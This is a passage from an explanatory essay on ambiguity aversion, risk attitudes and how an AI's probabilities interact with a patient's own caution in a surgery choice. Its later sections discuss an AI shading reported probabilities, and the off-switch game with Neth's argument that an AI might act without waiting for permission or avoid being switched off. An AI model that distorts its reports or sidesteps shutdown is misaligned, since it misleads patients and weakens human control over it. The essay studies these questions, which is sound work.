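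For surgery, the revealing fact could be the success rate in a large future trial. If the patient is equally happy to bet on the trial finding 40% or 80%, for the same prize, they think the two results are equally likely. Their caution then shows in how they value an option that gives 40 in the first case and 80 in the second. The patient with a γ of 0.1 values it at 47, but values a fair coin toss between 40 and 80 at 60. The beliefs and prizes are the same in both, so the gap of 13 comes from φ.

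Denti and Pomatto infer which candidates the person has in mind from the person's preferences, by looking for events that satisfy Savage's sure-thing principle. The principle is roughly that someone who would prefer an option whether or not an event happens should prefer it outright. A person who dislikes ambiguity can violate it for events such as the operation's success, but not for events that concern only which candidate is correct. Those events therefore reveal what information the person feels they are missing. In this form of the theory, the patient has a single overall probability of success, such as 0.6, and a list of facts that would make them sure of the odds. This also seems a natural format for an AI's report.

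Identifiability excludes cases where no trial could settle which rate is correct, such as when the 40% and 80% express only how far the patient trusts their own hunches. Denti and Pomatto think probabilities of that kind are problematic because it is hard to say what would reveal them, and because a person with probabilities about their own beliefs might as well have probabilities about those probabilities. Their theorem also assumes that the person considers a continuous range of candidates, so the example of a patient with just two rates is simpler than the cases it covers.

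Even when a person's beliefs and caution can be identified separately, they may not stay fixed, because people often become less averse to ambiguity as they become better off. If unrelated good fortune adds the same amount to the utility of every outcome, the exponential curve with fixed beliefs implies that the patient's choice should stay the same. But suppose the value of surgery rises from 47 to 53 while medication stays at 50, with the common gain left out of both figures. The patient may have become more optimistic, and now consider the 80% rate three times as likely as the 40% rate, or less cautious, with γ falling from 0.1 to about 0.036. If the AI then substitutes its own equal weights, surgery returns to 47 for the optimistic patient, who should have medication, but stays at 53 for the less cautious patient, who should have surgery.

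The weights in Ozbek's Choquet model could not distinguish these two patients. *Implicit Smooth Ambiguity* (Ozbek, 2026) lets both beliefs and attitude vary with how well off the person is, and describes choices that separate beliefs from attitude. Some of these choices move small amounts of utility between two states that belong to the same candidate, which reveals how likely the person thinks each state is under that candidate. Others offset a loss under one candidate with a gain under another, which reveals how likely the person thinks each candidate is and how sharply φ bends nearby. Repeating these choices at different levels of welfare shows whether beliefs or attitude have changed.

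Ozbek's results are firmer for belief than for attitude. A person's beliefs at each level are identified, but different φ curves at different levels need not mean that the attitude has changed. Ozbek gives further conditions under which a single curve fits every level, so that only beliefs vary. Ozbek also assumes that the candidates divide up the possible states in the same way at every level, and the method does not cover people who are neutral towards ambiguity.

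### Confidence rankings

The smooth model needs a number for how likely each candidate is. An adviser who can't give one number for the chance of success may find it no easier to give several numbers for the candidates. Hill asks only for an order. A confidence ranking is a nested family of sets of probabilities, in which a larger set makes a vaguer claim that the person holds with more confidence. The cautiousness coefficient then assigns one of these sets to each decision, following the maxim that higher stakes require more confidence. Hill leaves open what to do with the chosen set, but the maxmin rule is one natural choice. With that rule, the patient's problem might look like this:

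| Confidence the decision requires | Chance of success | Lowest expected utility of surgery | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.6 | 60 | Surgery |
| Medium | 0.55 to 0.65 | 55 | Surgery |
| High | 0.4 to 0.8 | 40 | Medication |

Two patients who share this ranking can still choose differently because they differ in caution, as when one wants high confidence before an operation and the other would accept medium confidence. Patients with different rankings disagree about the evidence. The same distinction shows whether Ann and Bob differ in belief or in taste, which the maxmin rule alone could not show.

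An AI can now update the beliefs without changing the person's caution. Suppose a new trial narrows the high-confidence range to between 0.52 and 0.68. The lowest expected utility of surgery at that level rises to 52, so even the patient who insists on high confidence should have the operation, though they are as cautious as before.

The theory also allows people to be more cautious when more is at stake. Hill describes an urn of 100 black and white balls, at least 10 of them black, from which someone has seen one black ball and one white ball drawn. This person might pay no more than $1 million for a bet that pays $10 million if the next ball is black, yet pay far more than 10 cents if the same bet pays $1. If utility is linear in money, the maxmin rule with a fixed set of probabilities requires the most they would pay to be the same fraction of the prize in both cases. Armendt wanted Buchak's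 theory to allow for similar sensitivity to stakes, though in examples with known odds rather than unclear ones like Hill's.

In public decisions, Hill would have experts supply the confidence ranking and policy makers set the cautiousness coefficient. The experts would say which judgements they hold more firmly than others, and the policy makers would decide how firmly a judgement must be held for a decision to rely on it.

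### The climate assessments

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change already reports probability and confidence separately. It uses set terms for the probability of an outcome, so that "likely" means 66–100% and "very unlikely" means 0–10%. It qualifies many of these statements with one of five levels of confidence, which reflect how much evidence there is and how well it agrees. Expected utility theory has no role for the confidence levels, and Bradley and colleagues proposed Hill's theory as a way to use them.

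Bradley and colleagues' main example is climate sensitivity, how much the world would eventually warm if atmospheric carbon dioxide doubled. The IPCC's fifth assessment stated with high confidence that it is likely to be between 1.5°C and 4.5°C, and with medium confidence that it is very unlikely to be above 6°C. They imagine the IPCC sorting probability distributions into tiers of plausibility. The top tier alone gives the medium-confidence judgements, and adding the second tier gives the high-confidence ones. In their illustration, the chance of more than 6°C is at most 10% at medium confidence and at most 20% at high confidence. A government with little at stake could plan for the lower figure, while one making an irreversible decision could plan for the higher.

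They argue that the smooth model would not fit this case because it multiplies and adds its weights. The IPCC ranks its confidence in different findings but does not state how much more confident it is in one than in another.

Bradley and colleagues found no case in which the IPCC reported on the same range at two levels of confidence. When authors choose a single level, they make part of the decision for their readers, just as an AI does when it reports a single range. The proposal is therefore for authors to report at more than one level where they can, and for policy makers to say beforehand which levels they need. The practice seems to have changed little. In the sixth assessment's findings on climate sensitivity, as Hill (2025) lists them in *Confidence in Beliefs and Rational Policy Making*, each range still has only one confidence level: likely between 2.5°C and 4°C with high confidence,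 and very likely below 5°C with medium confidence.

*The IPCC Uncertainty Framework* objects that the IPCC could not apply the proposal coherently, because it is unclear what the probability distributions in the tiers would represent. They might be candidates for the objective chances, with confidence measuring how likely a set is to contain the right one. That would make sense, but the published distributions for climate sensitivity mostly express incomplete knowledge of a physical quantity, and hardly any real randomness. They might instead be opinions that experts could reasonably hold given all the evidence, but then the IPCC would have almost no distributions to sort into tiers. One of the first ambitious attempts to combine the lines of evidence on climate sensitivity into a single distribution dates from 2020, and most climate variables have been studied much less. There is also no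 accepted method for ranking opinions that differ only in their starting assumptions.

If the IPCC instead sorted the distributions that individual studies have published, the resulting ranges would be arbitrary, because each distribution reflects only part of the evidence, such as ancient climates or recent temperatures, and so represents nobody's overall opinion. The paper also denies that confidence could be the weight of evidence, as Hill suggests, because every opinion based on all the evidence has the same evidence behind it. A person can also become more confident without new evidence, simply by making a vaguer claim.

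That last complaint is weaker than the others. It is reasonable to be surer that an operation's success rate is between 0.4 and 0.8 than that it is exactly 0.6, although this means confidence can't be the same thing as the amount of evidence. The other objections are serious for climate science, but they are about whether experts can construct a ranking. They don't show that such a ranking would mix belief with taste.

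An AI that advises on surgery is in a better position, because a success rate among similar patients is close to an objective chance, so the coherent first reading applies. The AI could use its records to report ranges that it thinks have a 50%, 90% or 99% chance of containing the true rate, and these would form a nested family. But an AI that can do this also has the numerical weights that the smooth model needs. Hill's theory therefore offers the least advantage when its rankings are easiest to construct.

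### Meaning the same by "high confidence"

Hill's separation can also fail when the AI and the patient mean different things by "high confidence". Suppose the AI uses the term for the range from 0.55 to 0.65, while the patient would use it only for 0.4 to 0.8. The patient asks for high confidence, and the AI calculates a worst case of 55 and recommends surgery, but the worst case by the patient's standard is 40. This happens even though neither is mistaken about the evidence or about what the patient wants.

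A cautiousness coefficient assigns each decision to a set in a particular ranking. If the AI's ranking replaces the patient's, the patient's coefficient does not apply to it until someone matches the levels of the two rankings.

Hill proposes a common scale for confidence, modelled on the way people use urns to compare degrees of belief. Suppose an urn holds 20 balls, each red or blue, and exactly half of a series of draws came up red. After 100 draws, everyone should be more confident than after 10 that the chance of red is at least 0.4. Ann and Bob can therefore express any level of confidence as the number of draws that would make them equally confident in this claim about the urn. If both give 100 for a judgement, they have the same level of confidence in it. Hill has built a web tool that elicits confidence this way.

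The patient could likewise say that an operation this serious needs judgements as secure as the one made after 100 draws, and the AI could report the range it holds at that level. This assumes that medical evidence and draws from an urn can be compared by weight. A long series of draws from one urn differs in kind from a few conflicting trials with different patients, and Hill leaves open how far the comparison extends. *The IPCC Uncertainty Framework* describes a workable scale for climate research as very unlikely, because authors would first need a ranking to put on it.

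### The price of each separation

Both theories separate belief from caution by adding structure, but people's ordinary choices reveal little about that structure. If a patient chooses medication over surgery, we learn only that, under one theory, γ is above 0.061, assuming the patient accepts the AI's two rates, or that, under the other, the patient's chosen range reaches below 0.5.

Even a complete record of someone's purchases can be too little to identify every part of the smooth model. Polemarchakis, Selden and Song (2025), in *Identification of smooth ambiguity*, give an example of two investors with the same beliefs and the same φ but different utility curves, who buy the same assets at every price. They prove that an observer can recover all the parts under certain conditions, including that the right assets are on sale. Depending on the version of the model, the market might need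 an asset whose odds are the same under every candidate, or one whose average return and variance differ under only one of them. The medical equivalent of the first would be a risky treatment whose success rate didn't depend on which of the conflicting studies was right, and few patients have such an option.

Under Hill's theory, an observer would need to see how someone handles the same bet at many different stakes. A person who always relies on the range from 0.55 to 0.65 may have no wider, more cautious range, or may have one but never have faced a decision important enough to call for it. Most people make few decisions as important as surgery, so their choices would seldom reveal the wider ranges in their ranking.

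An AI that supplies the beliefs doesn't have to learn the patient's own beliefs. It needs only γ or the cautiousness coefficient, which it could estimate by asking about imaginary treatments whose rates and evidence it describes itself. This avoids much of the problem that Polemarchakis and colleagues describe, but it depends on the patient accepting the description and on their attitude carrying over to the real treatment. Klibanoff and colleagues defended the second assumption against Epstein's argument, but they showed only that the model allows a stable attitude, not that patients have one.

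Neither theory, in its standard form, covers caution about known odds. If everyone agrees that the chance of success is exactly 0.6, surgery is worth 60 under both theories, whatever the patient's γ or cautiousness coefficient. The patient with r(p) = p² would still want the medication. A patient who dislikes both known risks and unclear odds would have to supply a risk function as well.

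## What happens to a person's attitude when an AI's probabilities replace their own?

Suppose the patient has supplied utilities, a risk function and an attitude to ambiguity, and the AI now supplies the beliefs. The patient's attitudes may not change, but how much they affect the choice depends on what the AI reports. If the AI reports a single probability, the patient's attitude to ambiguity has no effect on the choice. Reporting a range of probabilities instead may add caution that isn't the patient's.

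### A single number

If the AI reports only that surgery has a 0.6 chance of success, the patient's risk function works as before, but their attitude to ambiguity no longer affects the choice.

The maxmin patient has read conflicting reports and refuses surgery because its chance of success could be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.8. If the AI's 0.6 replaces that range, surgery is worth 60 and they should have it, even though their utilities and their dislike of unclear odds have not changed.

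The patient may want this, since someone who avoids unclear odds has good reason to welcome clear ones. If the AI has the records of a million similar operations, 60% of them successful, a patient who studied those records would also abandon the wide range. But the AI may only have read the same conflicting reports, treated success rates of 40% and 80% as equally likely, and reported the average. It then has no more evidence than the patient about which rate is right. A maxmin patient who was told about both possible rates would refuse surgery, and so would a patient with a γ of 0.1. Designing the AI to report only the average in effect sets γ to 0 for everyone, so both patients would choose surgery without being able to tell that their caution had played no part in the decision.

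The number therefore helps the patient if the AI's evidence justifies its precision, and overrides the patient if it doesn't. A good track record is one kind of justification. A forecaster is well calibrated if about 60% of the events to which it gives a probability of 0.6 actually happen. If an AI has made thousands of 0.6 forecasts about operations and 60% of those operations succeeded, the patient can treat their own operation as a draw from that collection. The odds of the draw are known, even if nobody knows the success rate of this particular operation. This works only if the operation is like the others. A record of routine operations is weak evidence about a rare one, and if all the forecasts about a new technique rely on the same flawed trial, they will all be wrong together.

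Greater accuracy alone is not enough, because an AI that is usually more accurate than the patient can still be quite unsure of the odds in a particular case. Its accuracy does give the patient a reason to prefer its 0.6 to their own guess. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* quotes a February 2026 summary by the Forecasting Research Institute, according to which AI systems are expected to surpass top human forecasters within a few years, though people disagree about how much this would matter. Good Judgment has a stake in human forecasting.

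Agreement between the AI and a doctor is also weaker evidence than it looks, because people and models tend to make similar errors. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) compared human forecasts of current events and experimental results with those of GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini, two earlier OpenAI models. When the human forecasts were too optimistic, the models' forecasts tended to be too. The paper also proposes a cautious rule for combining the two forecasts. In simulations with strongly correlated errors, the rule did no better than a precise human forecast alone, but the AI's forecast became more useful as the human one got worse. A patient with only a vague guess therefore has more to gain from an AI's probability than a surgeon who knows the operation well.

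### A range

When an AI reports a range of probabilities, the patient's attitude to ambiguity can affect the choice, but someone has to decide how wide the range should be. Suppose the AI's uncertainty about the success rate follows a bell curve centred on 0.6, with a standard deviation of 0.1. The table shows what a maxmin patient would do with three honest reports of that uncertainty.

| Probability that the range contains the true rate | Range | Value of surgery | Choice |
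|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.53 to 0.67 | 53 | Surgery |
| 80% | 0.47 to 0.73 | 47 | Medication |
| 95% | 0.40 to 0.80 | 40 | Medication |

The evidence and the patient are the same in every row, but the advice changes at a confidence level of about 68%. Hill worried that experts might let their own taste for caution affect the ranges they report. The table shows that the problem remains even if the AI has no such taste, because it still has to use some confidence level. A developer who chooses 95% because scientific journals usually use it has also chosen medication for this patient, probably without meaning to.

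The AI's record can't determine which range it should report. The record can show whether the AI's 95% ranges contain the true rate 95% of the time, but an AI could pass the same test at every level in the table. If the AI reported several ranges, as in a confidence ranking, the patient could choose between them.

A separate number for caution doesn't remove the problem either. A patient with an α of 0.75 values surgery at 50 if the AI reports its 95% range. If the AI switches to its 68% range, 0.5 to 0.7, the same α gives a value of 55, and the patient should now have surgery although only the format has changed. To keep the value at 50, α would have to rise to 1, and with the 50% range no α would be high enough. An α estimated with one kind of range is therefore unreliable with another, much as a γ estimated on one utility scale is unreliable on another.

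### Caution counted twice

An AI can also add caution to a single number. Its developer may worry about giving patients false hope and train it to report lower chances of success than it believes. Suppose it thinks the chance of success is 0.6 but reports 0.36, which is the weight a cautious person with the risk function r(p) = p² would give to 0.6. If the patient has that risk function too, success gets a weight of 0.36², or about 0.13. Surgery is then worth 13 instead of 36, because the calculation applies the same caution twice.

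In this case the patient would have taken the medication anyway. But suppose the true chance of success is 0.8. The AI reports 0.64, so the patient gives success a weight of 0.41, values surgery at 41, and chooses medication, which they value at 50. If the AI had reported 0.8, the patient would have valued surgery at 64 and chosen it. The AI's adjustment means the patient chooses surgery only when the true chance of success is above 0.841, instead of 0.707. Patients whose chance is between those two figures get medication when surgery would be better by their own standards.

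The adjusted number also misleads anyone else who uses it. A hospital that relied on 0.36 to plan for 100 such operations would prepare for 64 failures when it should expect 40. People with different stakes may need the same forecast, which is a reason to keep caution out of it even when every patient is cautious.

Checking the AI's calibration would expose the adjustment, because 60% of the patients who were told "0.36" would recover. Caution is harder to detect in a range. If an AI reports its 95% range as an 80% range, the range will contain the true value too often. But if it labels the range correctly, it has made no factual error, even if the extra width is unhelpful to the patient.

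A person can reasonably discount a probability twice. Wakker divides a decision weight into a belief part and a risk function applied to it, and the belief part may already be low because the person dislikes unclear odds. A patient whose probability of success ranges from 0.4 to 0.8 might use 0.4 because the odds are unclear, then apply the risk function r(p) = p², which gives success a weight of only 0.16. Both discounts are the patient's own, and the patient may endorse both. The AI should not add a third, or make either of these for the patient without telling them.

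The danger of an AI's attitude replacing a person's own is probably greater when the person asks what to do than when they ask how likely something is. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) had language models choose between a gamble with known even odds and an urn with unknown odds. Most of the models chose the known odds almost every time, a much stronger aversion to ambiguity than people typically show. In two small models, Qwen3-4B and Olmo3-7B, the researchers could weaken this aversion by steering the model towards sadness, so it may not be very stable. These results don't show that the models distort the probabilities they report. But if a patient asked such a model to choose a treatment, the choice would reflect the model's aversion to ambiguity as well as its knowledge.

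### Doubts about the AI

The patient may also doubt the AI's number. If they think the AI could be wrong by 0.1 in either direction, its 0.6 becomes a range of 0.5 to 0.7, and surgery is worth 50 under the maxmin rule. This doubt is a belief, so under the split it should come from the AI. But the patient can also doubt an AI's assurance that its forecasts are accurate, so they need to get at least this belief from elsewhere, perhaps from someone who has independently checked the AI's record.

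In practice, people who hear from an AI only partly replace their own beliefs. Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, showed 377 participants photographs of faces and asked how likely each person pictured was to be over 21. An AI then said "More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21", and participants could revise their answers. On average, their answers moved only 0.07 towards the AI's opinion. They moved most when the AI contradicted a belief that participants were nearly sure of, and hardly at all when it confirmed one. These patterns appeared whether or not the researchers had told participants how accurate the AI was.

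The experiment measured beliefs, not attitudes to ambiguity, but it shows a practical difficulty with splitting beliefs and values between an AI and a person. Suppose a patient who maximises expected utility puts the chance of success at 0.4, then raises it to 0.47 after hearing the AI's estimate of 0.6. Surgery is then worth 47 to them, so they still prefer medication, but an AI that uses its own estimate will recommend surgery. The AI's messages in the experiment would also be too vague for some patients. "More likely to succeed than to fail" is enough information for this patient to decide, but not for one with r(p) = p².

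Even a patient who accepts the AI's probability may treat it differently from other probabilities. Economists call it source dependence when people weigh equal probabilities differently depending on where the uncertainty comes from. *The Rich Domain of Uncertainty* (Abdellaoui, Baillon and colleagues, 2010) measured this for the temperature in Paris, the French stock index and the temperature in a remote country. The researchers first found each person's own probabilities by dividing the possible temperatures or index changes into intervals on which the person was equally willing to bet. They then asked what sure sum the person considered as good as a bet on each interval. From the answers they calculated a source function, which turns the person's probabilities into decision weights, as Buchak's r does, but can differ between sources.

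The differences were large for one participant. The researchers summarised this person's choices with a straight line for each source, and the table shows what those lines imply for the choice between surgery and medication.

| If the patient treated the AI's forecast like | Weight of a 0.6 chance | Chance needed to choose surgery |
|---|---|---|
| Known odds | 0.49 | 0.61 |
| The temperature in Paris | 0.46 | 0.77 |
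| The French stock index | 0.37 | Certainty |
| The temperature in a remote country | 0.25 | Certainty |

The researchers picked this participant as an illustration, and most people's attitudes vary less. On the average lines for everyone who had a chance of real winnings, the weight of a 0.6 chance was about 0.63 for known odds and between 0.53 and 0.57 for the other sources. An AI that had measured this participant's attitude with known odds would recommend surgery at a 0.7 chance of success, but the participant would want medication if they regarded the AI's forecasts the way they regard weather forecasts.

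Source dependence also affects how much a person benefits from new information. When the AI raises its estimate from 0.4 to 0.6, the weight this participant gives to success rises by about 0.12 if they treat the estimate as known odds, but by only 0.04 if they treat it like a probability about the temperature in Paris. Abdellaoui and colleagues call this weak response "likelihood insensitivity". A patient with strong likelihood insensitivity might accept every revision the AI makes but rarely change their choice.

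A person's attitude measured in one setting still helps predict their attitude in others. In the same experiment, how pessimistic people were about known odds correlated strongly with how pessimistic they were about each of the other sources (0.78 to 0.86). In *Ambiguity Attitudes about Investments*, Anantanasuwong, Kouwenberg and colleagues asked a representative sample of investors about a familiar company's stock, a local and a foreign stock index, and a cryptocurrency. They similarly found that a single factor could summarise a person's aversion to ambiguity across all four, although the amount of ambiguity people perceived varied with the asset. This is encouraging for splitting the work between an AI's beliefs and a person's values, because perceived ambiguity is the part an AI might be able to correct. But *Measuring natural source dependence* found clear differences between sources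 in three sets of data, and these differences varied from person to person, so a standard adjustment is unlikely to suit everyone.

A few experiments have compared attitudes to AI and human sources. In *Trusting Human Versus Machine Predictions as a Decision Under Ambiguity*, participants decided how far to trust financial forecasts from a human analyst or a machine-learning system. Their attitudes to ambiguity were similar for both, but they expected the machine to be more accurate. People with greater likelihood insensitivity were less likely to let such expectations affect their trust. Delle Foglie, Papa and Spagnolo, in *Rage Against the Machine or Humans?*, had people play a trust game with either a human or a machine that made the same choices with the same probabilities. Participants' attitudes to ambiguity and beliefs about their partner's behaviour didn't differ between the two,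 but they trusted the human less.

Other studies differ on whether people think less of AI advice. *Man vs. Machine* (Stradi and Verdickt, 2024) found that 3,600 US participants responded less to an analyst's forecast if the analyst had used AI, because they considered such forecasts less credible. *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion* (Antoniou, 2025) found no general preference for human answers to economic questions. Opinions about an AI's accuracy probably depend on the task and on which AI people have in mind, and a published track record could correct mistaken ones.

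The two experiments that measured attitudes to ambiguity both suggest that an attitude measured with a human expert will carry over to an AI. An attitude measured with an urn may not carry over, because people tend to avoid urns with unknown odds, while the participants who judged financial forecasts were ambiguity-seeking towards both human and AI analysts. An AI that relied on the urn result would have wrongly assumed that these participants disliked ambiguity. None of these experiments involved a choice like surgery, and Nakamura and Kimura (2026) note in *How can AI probabilities be informative?* that little is known about whether people value a probability differently when it comes from an AI instead of a human expert.

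### An AI with caution built in

An AI that acts for someone, instead of only advising them, can have an attitude to ambiguity built into its decision rule. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, describe such an agent. It learns by choosing actions and receiving rewards, and it considers many world-models, each a complete hypothesis about how its actions lead to observations and rewards. It assigns each model a probability, which it updates by Bayes' rule. Before it acts, it selects models, starting with the most probable, until their combined probability exceeds a fixed number β. It then follows the plan whose lowest expected reward across those models is highest.

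Suppose the agent chooses the patient's treatment, using the patient's utilities as its rewards. The agent gives a probability of 0.6 to a model in which surgery works 60% of the time, 0.25 to one in which it works 80%, and 0.15 to one in which it works 40%.

| β | Success rates the agent considers | Worst-case value of surgery | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 60% | 60 | Surgery |
| 0.8 | 60% and 80% | 60 | Surgery |
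| 0.9 | 60%, 80% and 40% | 40 | Medication |

The probabilities of the models are the agent's beliefs, and β is its caution. The agent follows the maxmin rule with a set that it builds from its own beliefs, so anyone who can inspect it can tell its beliefs from its caution, which was impossible with Ann and Bob. But the designers set β, and the patient supplies only the rewards. β works like the 80% or 95% in an AI's reported range, except that here the patient never sees the range.

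The agent can also hand a decision to a mentor, who may be a human. For each decision, it picks a world-model and a model of the mentor at random according to their probabilities, and calculates how well the mentor would do in that world. The agent defers to the mentor if the result exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random margin, or if its own worst-case value is zero. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor, and that the probability that it asks for help falls towards zero.

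Their main safety result is that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never be the first to cause a given kind of event, even if its designers can't define that event. The proof uses a world-model that matches the real world perfectly until a disaster happens and gives zero reward forever after. Until then, no observation can favor the true model over this one. If β is high enough, the agent always includes this model among those it considers, so any action that would cause the disaster has a worst-case value of zero. The agent then does something else or asks the mentor.

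How high β must be depends on the agent's initial beliefs. If w is the probability it first gave to the disaster model, then

probability of never causing the disaster first ≥ 1 − (1 − β) / w

If w is 0.1, a β of 0.99 guarantees a probability of at least 90%. If w is 0.001, the same guarantee requires a β of 0.9999, and a β of 0.99 guarantees nothing. So although β is purely a measure of caution, nobody can choose it sensibly without knowing the beliefs it will be combined with. Designers can't simply make β as high as possible either, because extreme pessimism did more harm than good in earlier experiments that Cohen and Hutter cite. Their agent is a theoretical ideal that would take far too much computation to build, except with very simple world-models. Its guarantees also assume that one of its models is true.

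The agent is cautious only about what it hasn't yet learned. As it learns, the predictions of its most probable models converge on the truth for the actions it takes, and once they all give surgery a 60% chance of working, surgery is worth 60 whatever β is. A patient with r(p) = p² would still want medication. Making that patient the mentor would not be enough to protect their preference. In one of Cohen and Hutter's examples, the mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between an action with a reward of 1 and another with a reward of 1/2, and the agent learns to choose the better action more than half the time, whatever its β. This improves on the mentor, who chose the worse action half the time. But the agent compares plans by their average reward, so if a mentor kept choosing medication because they disliked risk, the agent would treat that as the same kind of mistake.

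## Would an AI with such an attitude still want to learn from people?

An AI that acts for a patient can often find out more before it chooses, by ordering a test or asking the patient what they want. If it maximises expected utility, it never expects free information to leave it worse off. But if it takes on a cautious patient's attitude to risk or ambiguity, it may prefer not to have that information. This matters beyond medical tests because one well-known argument that an AI would let people switch it off assumes that the AI values what it learns from them.

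### Good's theorem

In 1967, the statistician I. J. Good proved that an expected utility maximiser should never expect to do worse by looking at free evidence before choosing. Suppose a free test comes out positive for 60% of patients like this one. Surgery works for 75% of those who test positive and 37.5% of those who test negative, so its overall chance of success is still 60%. The table shows the expected utilities.

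| | Positive (0.6) | Negative (0.4) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surgery | 75 | 37.5 | 60 |
| Medication | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Better of the two | 75 | 50 | 65 |

Without the test, the patient must choose the same treatment in both columns, and surgery's 60 is the best they can do. With the test, they can choose the better treatment in each column, which is worth 65. Bradley and Steele (2016), in *Can Free Evidence Be Bad?*, explain the general proof in the same way: the average of the columns' highest values can't be lower than the highest average. In symbols, if E stands for a possible result,

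sum over all E of P(E) × (highest EU given E) ≥ highest EU without the evidence

The two sides are equal if no result would change the choice.

The theorem assumes that learning the evidence changes neither the options nor their utilities. This excludes a friend's offer to reveal the end of a novel, since knowing the ending could make the novel less enjoyable to read. The theorem also assumes that the person is certain they will update their probabilities by Bayes' rule and then maximise expected utility.

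### A free test that a cautious patient would refuse

Now take the patient with r(p) = p². After a positive result, surgery is worth 0.75² × 100 = 56.25, so they would choose it over medication. After a negative result it is worth only 14, so they would choose medication. Seen from beforehand, taking the test therefore means a 0.45 chance of 100, a 0.40 chance of 50 and a 0.15 chance of 0. If we start from the worst outcome, as Buchak's formula requires, this is worth

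0 + 0.85² × 50 + 0.45² × 50 = 46.25

Medication without the test is worth 50. The patient should refuse the test and give up to 3.75 units of utility to avoid it.

Campbell-Moore and Salow (2019), in *Avoiding Risk and Avoiding Evidence*, report Buchak's diagnosis that evidence can mislead. Without the test, this patient would take the medication, which guarantees 50. Taking the test gives them a 45% chance of gaining 50, if it is positive and surgery works, and a 15% chance of losing 50, if it is positive and surgery fails. An expected utility maximiser would readily accept these odds. For the cautious patient, losing the guarantee of 50 lowers the value of testing by about 13.9, while the chance of full success adds only 10.1.

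The patient objects only to some tests. A perfect test, positive for exactly the 60% of patients whom surgery would cure, would be worth 68 to them. If an imperfect test is also positive for 60% of patients, this patient refuses it only when a positive result raises the chance of success to between about 0.71 and 0.80. Below that range, the result would never lead them to choose surgery, and above it, the benefit outweighs the risk.

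Anyone who makes the usual Allais choices will also avoid some free evidence. Suppose they can learn whether their ticket is one of the first eleven. If it is, the choice between A and B becomes the same as the choice between C and D, and if it isn't, the choice doesn't matter. Someone who prefers A and D must therefore change their mind in one of the two problems after learning that their ticket is one of the eleven. With r(p) = p², they switch from A to B, so they would rather not know when choosing between A and B.

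All this assumes that the person foresees their later choice and treats it as fixed, which philosophers call sophisticated choice. If the patient could be sure of taking the medication whatever the result, having the test would be worth 50, the same as not having it.

### When evidence makes the odds less clear

People who use a set of probabilities can avoid free evidence for a different reason: it can widen a precise probability into a range, which is known as dilation. In Bradley and Steele's example, ten black and ten white marbles are divided between two urns, ten to each urn, in an unknown way. A fair coin selects an urn, and someone draws a marble from it. A bet pays 3 if the marble is black and loses 1 if it is white. Before a person learns which urn the coin selected, the chance of black is exactly one half, so the bet is worth 1. Afterwards, the chance could be anything from 0 to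 1, whichever urn it is. A person who follows the maxmin rule would then refuse the bet and get 0, so they should pay up to 1 not to find out which urn was selected.

The patient could face the same problem. Suppose half of all patients carry a genetic marker, and surgery works for 80% of one group and 40% of the other, but nobody knows which group does better. Without a test for the marker, the chance of success is 0.6 and surgery is worth 60. After the test, whatever the result, the chance is either 0.4 or 0.8, and nobody knows which. A maxmin patient would then choose medication, so the test reduces the value of their treatment from 60 to 50. Under the smooth model, a patient with a γ of 0.1 would also refuse the test, because surgery would be worth only 47 afterwards.

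*When Ignorance is Bliss* shows that using new information can make predictions much worse. Suppose an event has a known probability of 0.95, and a forecaster observes something whose connection with the event is completely unknown. A forecaster who ignores the observation and predicts the event will be right 95% of the time. One who updates the whole set of probabilities and guards against the worst case will toss a coin instead, and be right half the time.

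Bradley and Steele respond with a more permissive rule, which excludes an option only if another has higher expected utility under every probability function in the set. After the marker test, this rule allows both surgery and medication. They prove that the rule never requires anyone to pay to avoid free evidence, although it sometimes permits doing so. That may be enough to defend a person's rationality, but it doesn't assure us that an AI will ask when the rule also permits it not to.

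### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies a robot that aims to maximise a person's utility but isn't sure what the person wants. The robot can carry out a plan at once, which gives the person an unknown utility, or switch itself off, which gives 0. It can also propose the plan and wait for the person to either let it go ahead or switch the robot off.

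A rational person will allow the plan exactly when its utility is at least 0. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that, with such a person, a robot that maximises expected utility never does better by acting without permission. If the robot thinks the plan could turn out either good or bad for the person, waiting for permission is strictly better. They compare the proof to the theorem about free information, since the person's decision reveals whether the plan is good.

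In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth (2025) repeats an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, one of the game's inventors. An assistant called Rob is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks its utility to her could be anything from −40 to 60, with every value equally likely. Booking at once has an expected utility of 10. If Rob asks first, there is a 60% chance that Alice will approve, and the average utility in those cases is 30, so asking has an expected utility of 18.

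People make mistakes, however, and a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch. If the robot's uncertainty about the plan's utility follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that

incentive to wait = σ² × s − |μ| × c

Here, s measures how strongly the person's willingness to allow the plan depends on the plan's utility, and c is the probability that the person overrules the robot's best guess. The robot should wait if the result is positive, so it has more reason to wait when it is less sure what the person wants and when the person's decisions depend more on the plan's merits. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) also allows for people who are not fully rational, and finds that an AI will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain about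 the person's utility.

### Why the machine might not wait

Neth argues that uncertainty about human preferences is not enough to make an AI defer, because the AI might not value learning. This could happen if it uses Buchak's theory or a set of probabilities. Even if it maximises expected utility, it might doubt that it will update correctly, since exact updating by Bayes' rule is computationally intractable in general.

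In the original game, though, an attitude to risk or ambiguity wouldn't stop the robot from waiting. A person who knows what they want and answers accurately always gives the robot the better of the plan's utility and 0, so waiting is at least as good as either alternative whatever that utility turns out to be. Neither Buchak's theory nor the maxmin rule ranks such an option lower. If Rob had the risk function r(p) = p², booking would be worth about −6.7, doing nothing 0 and asking 7.2.

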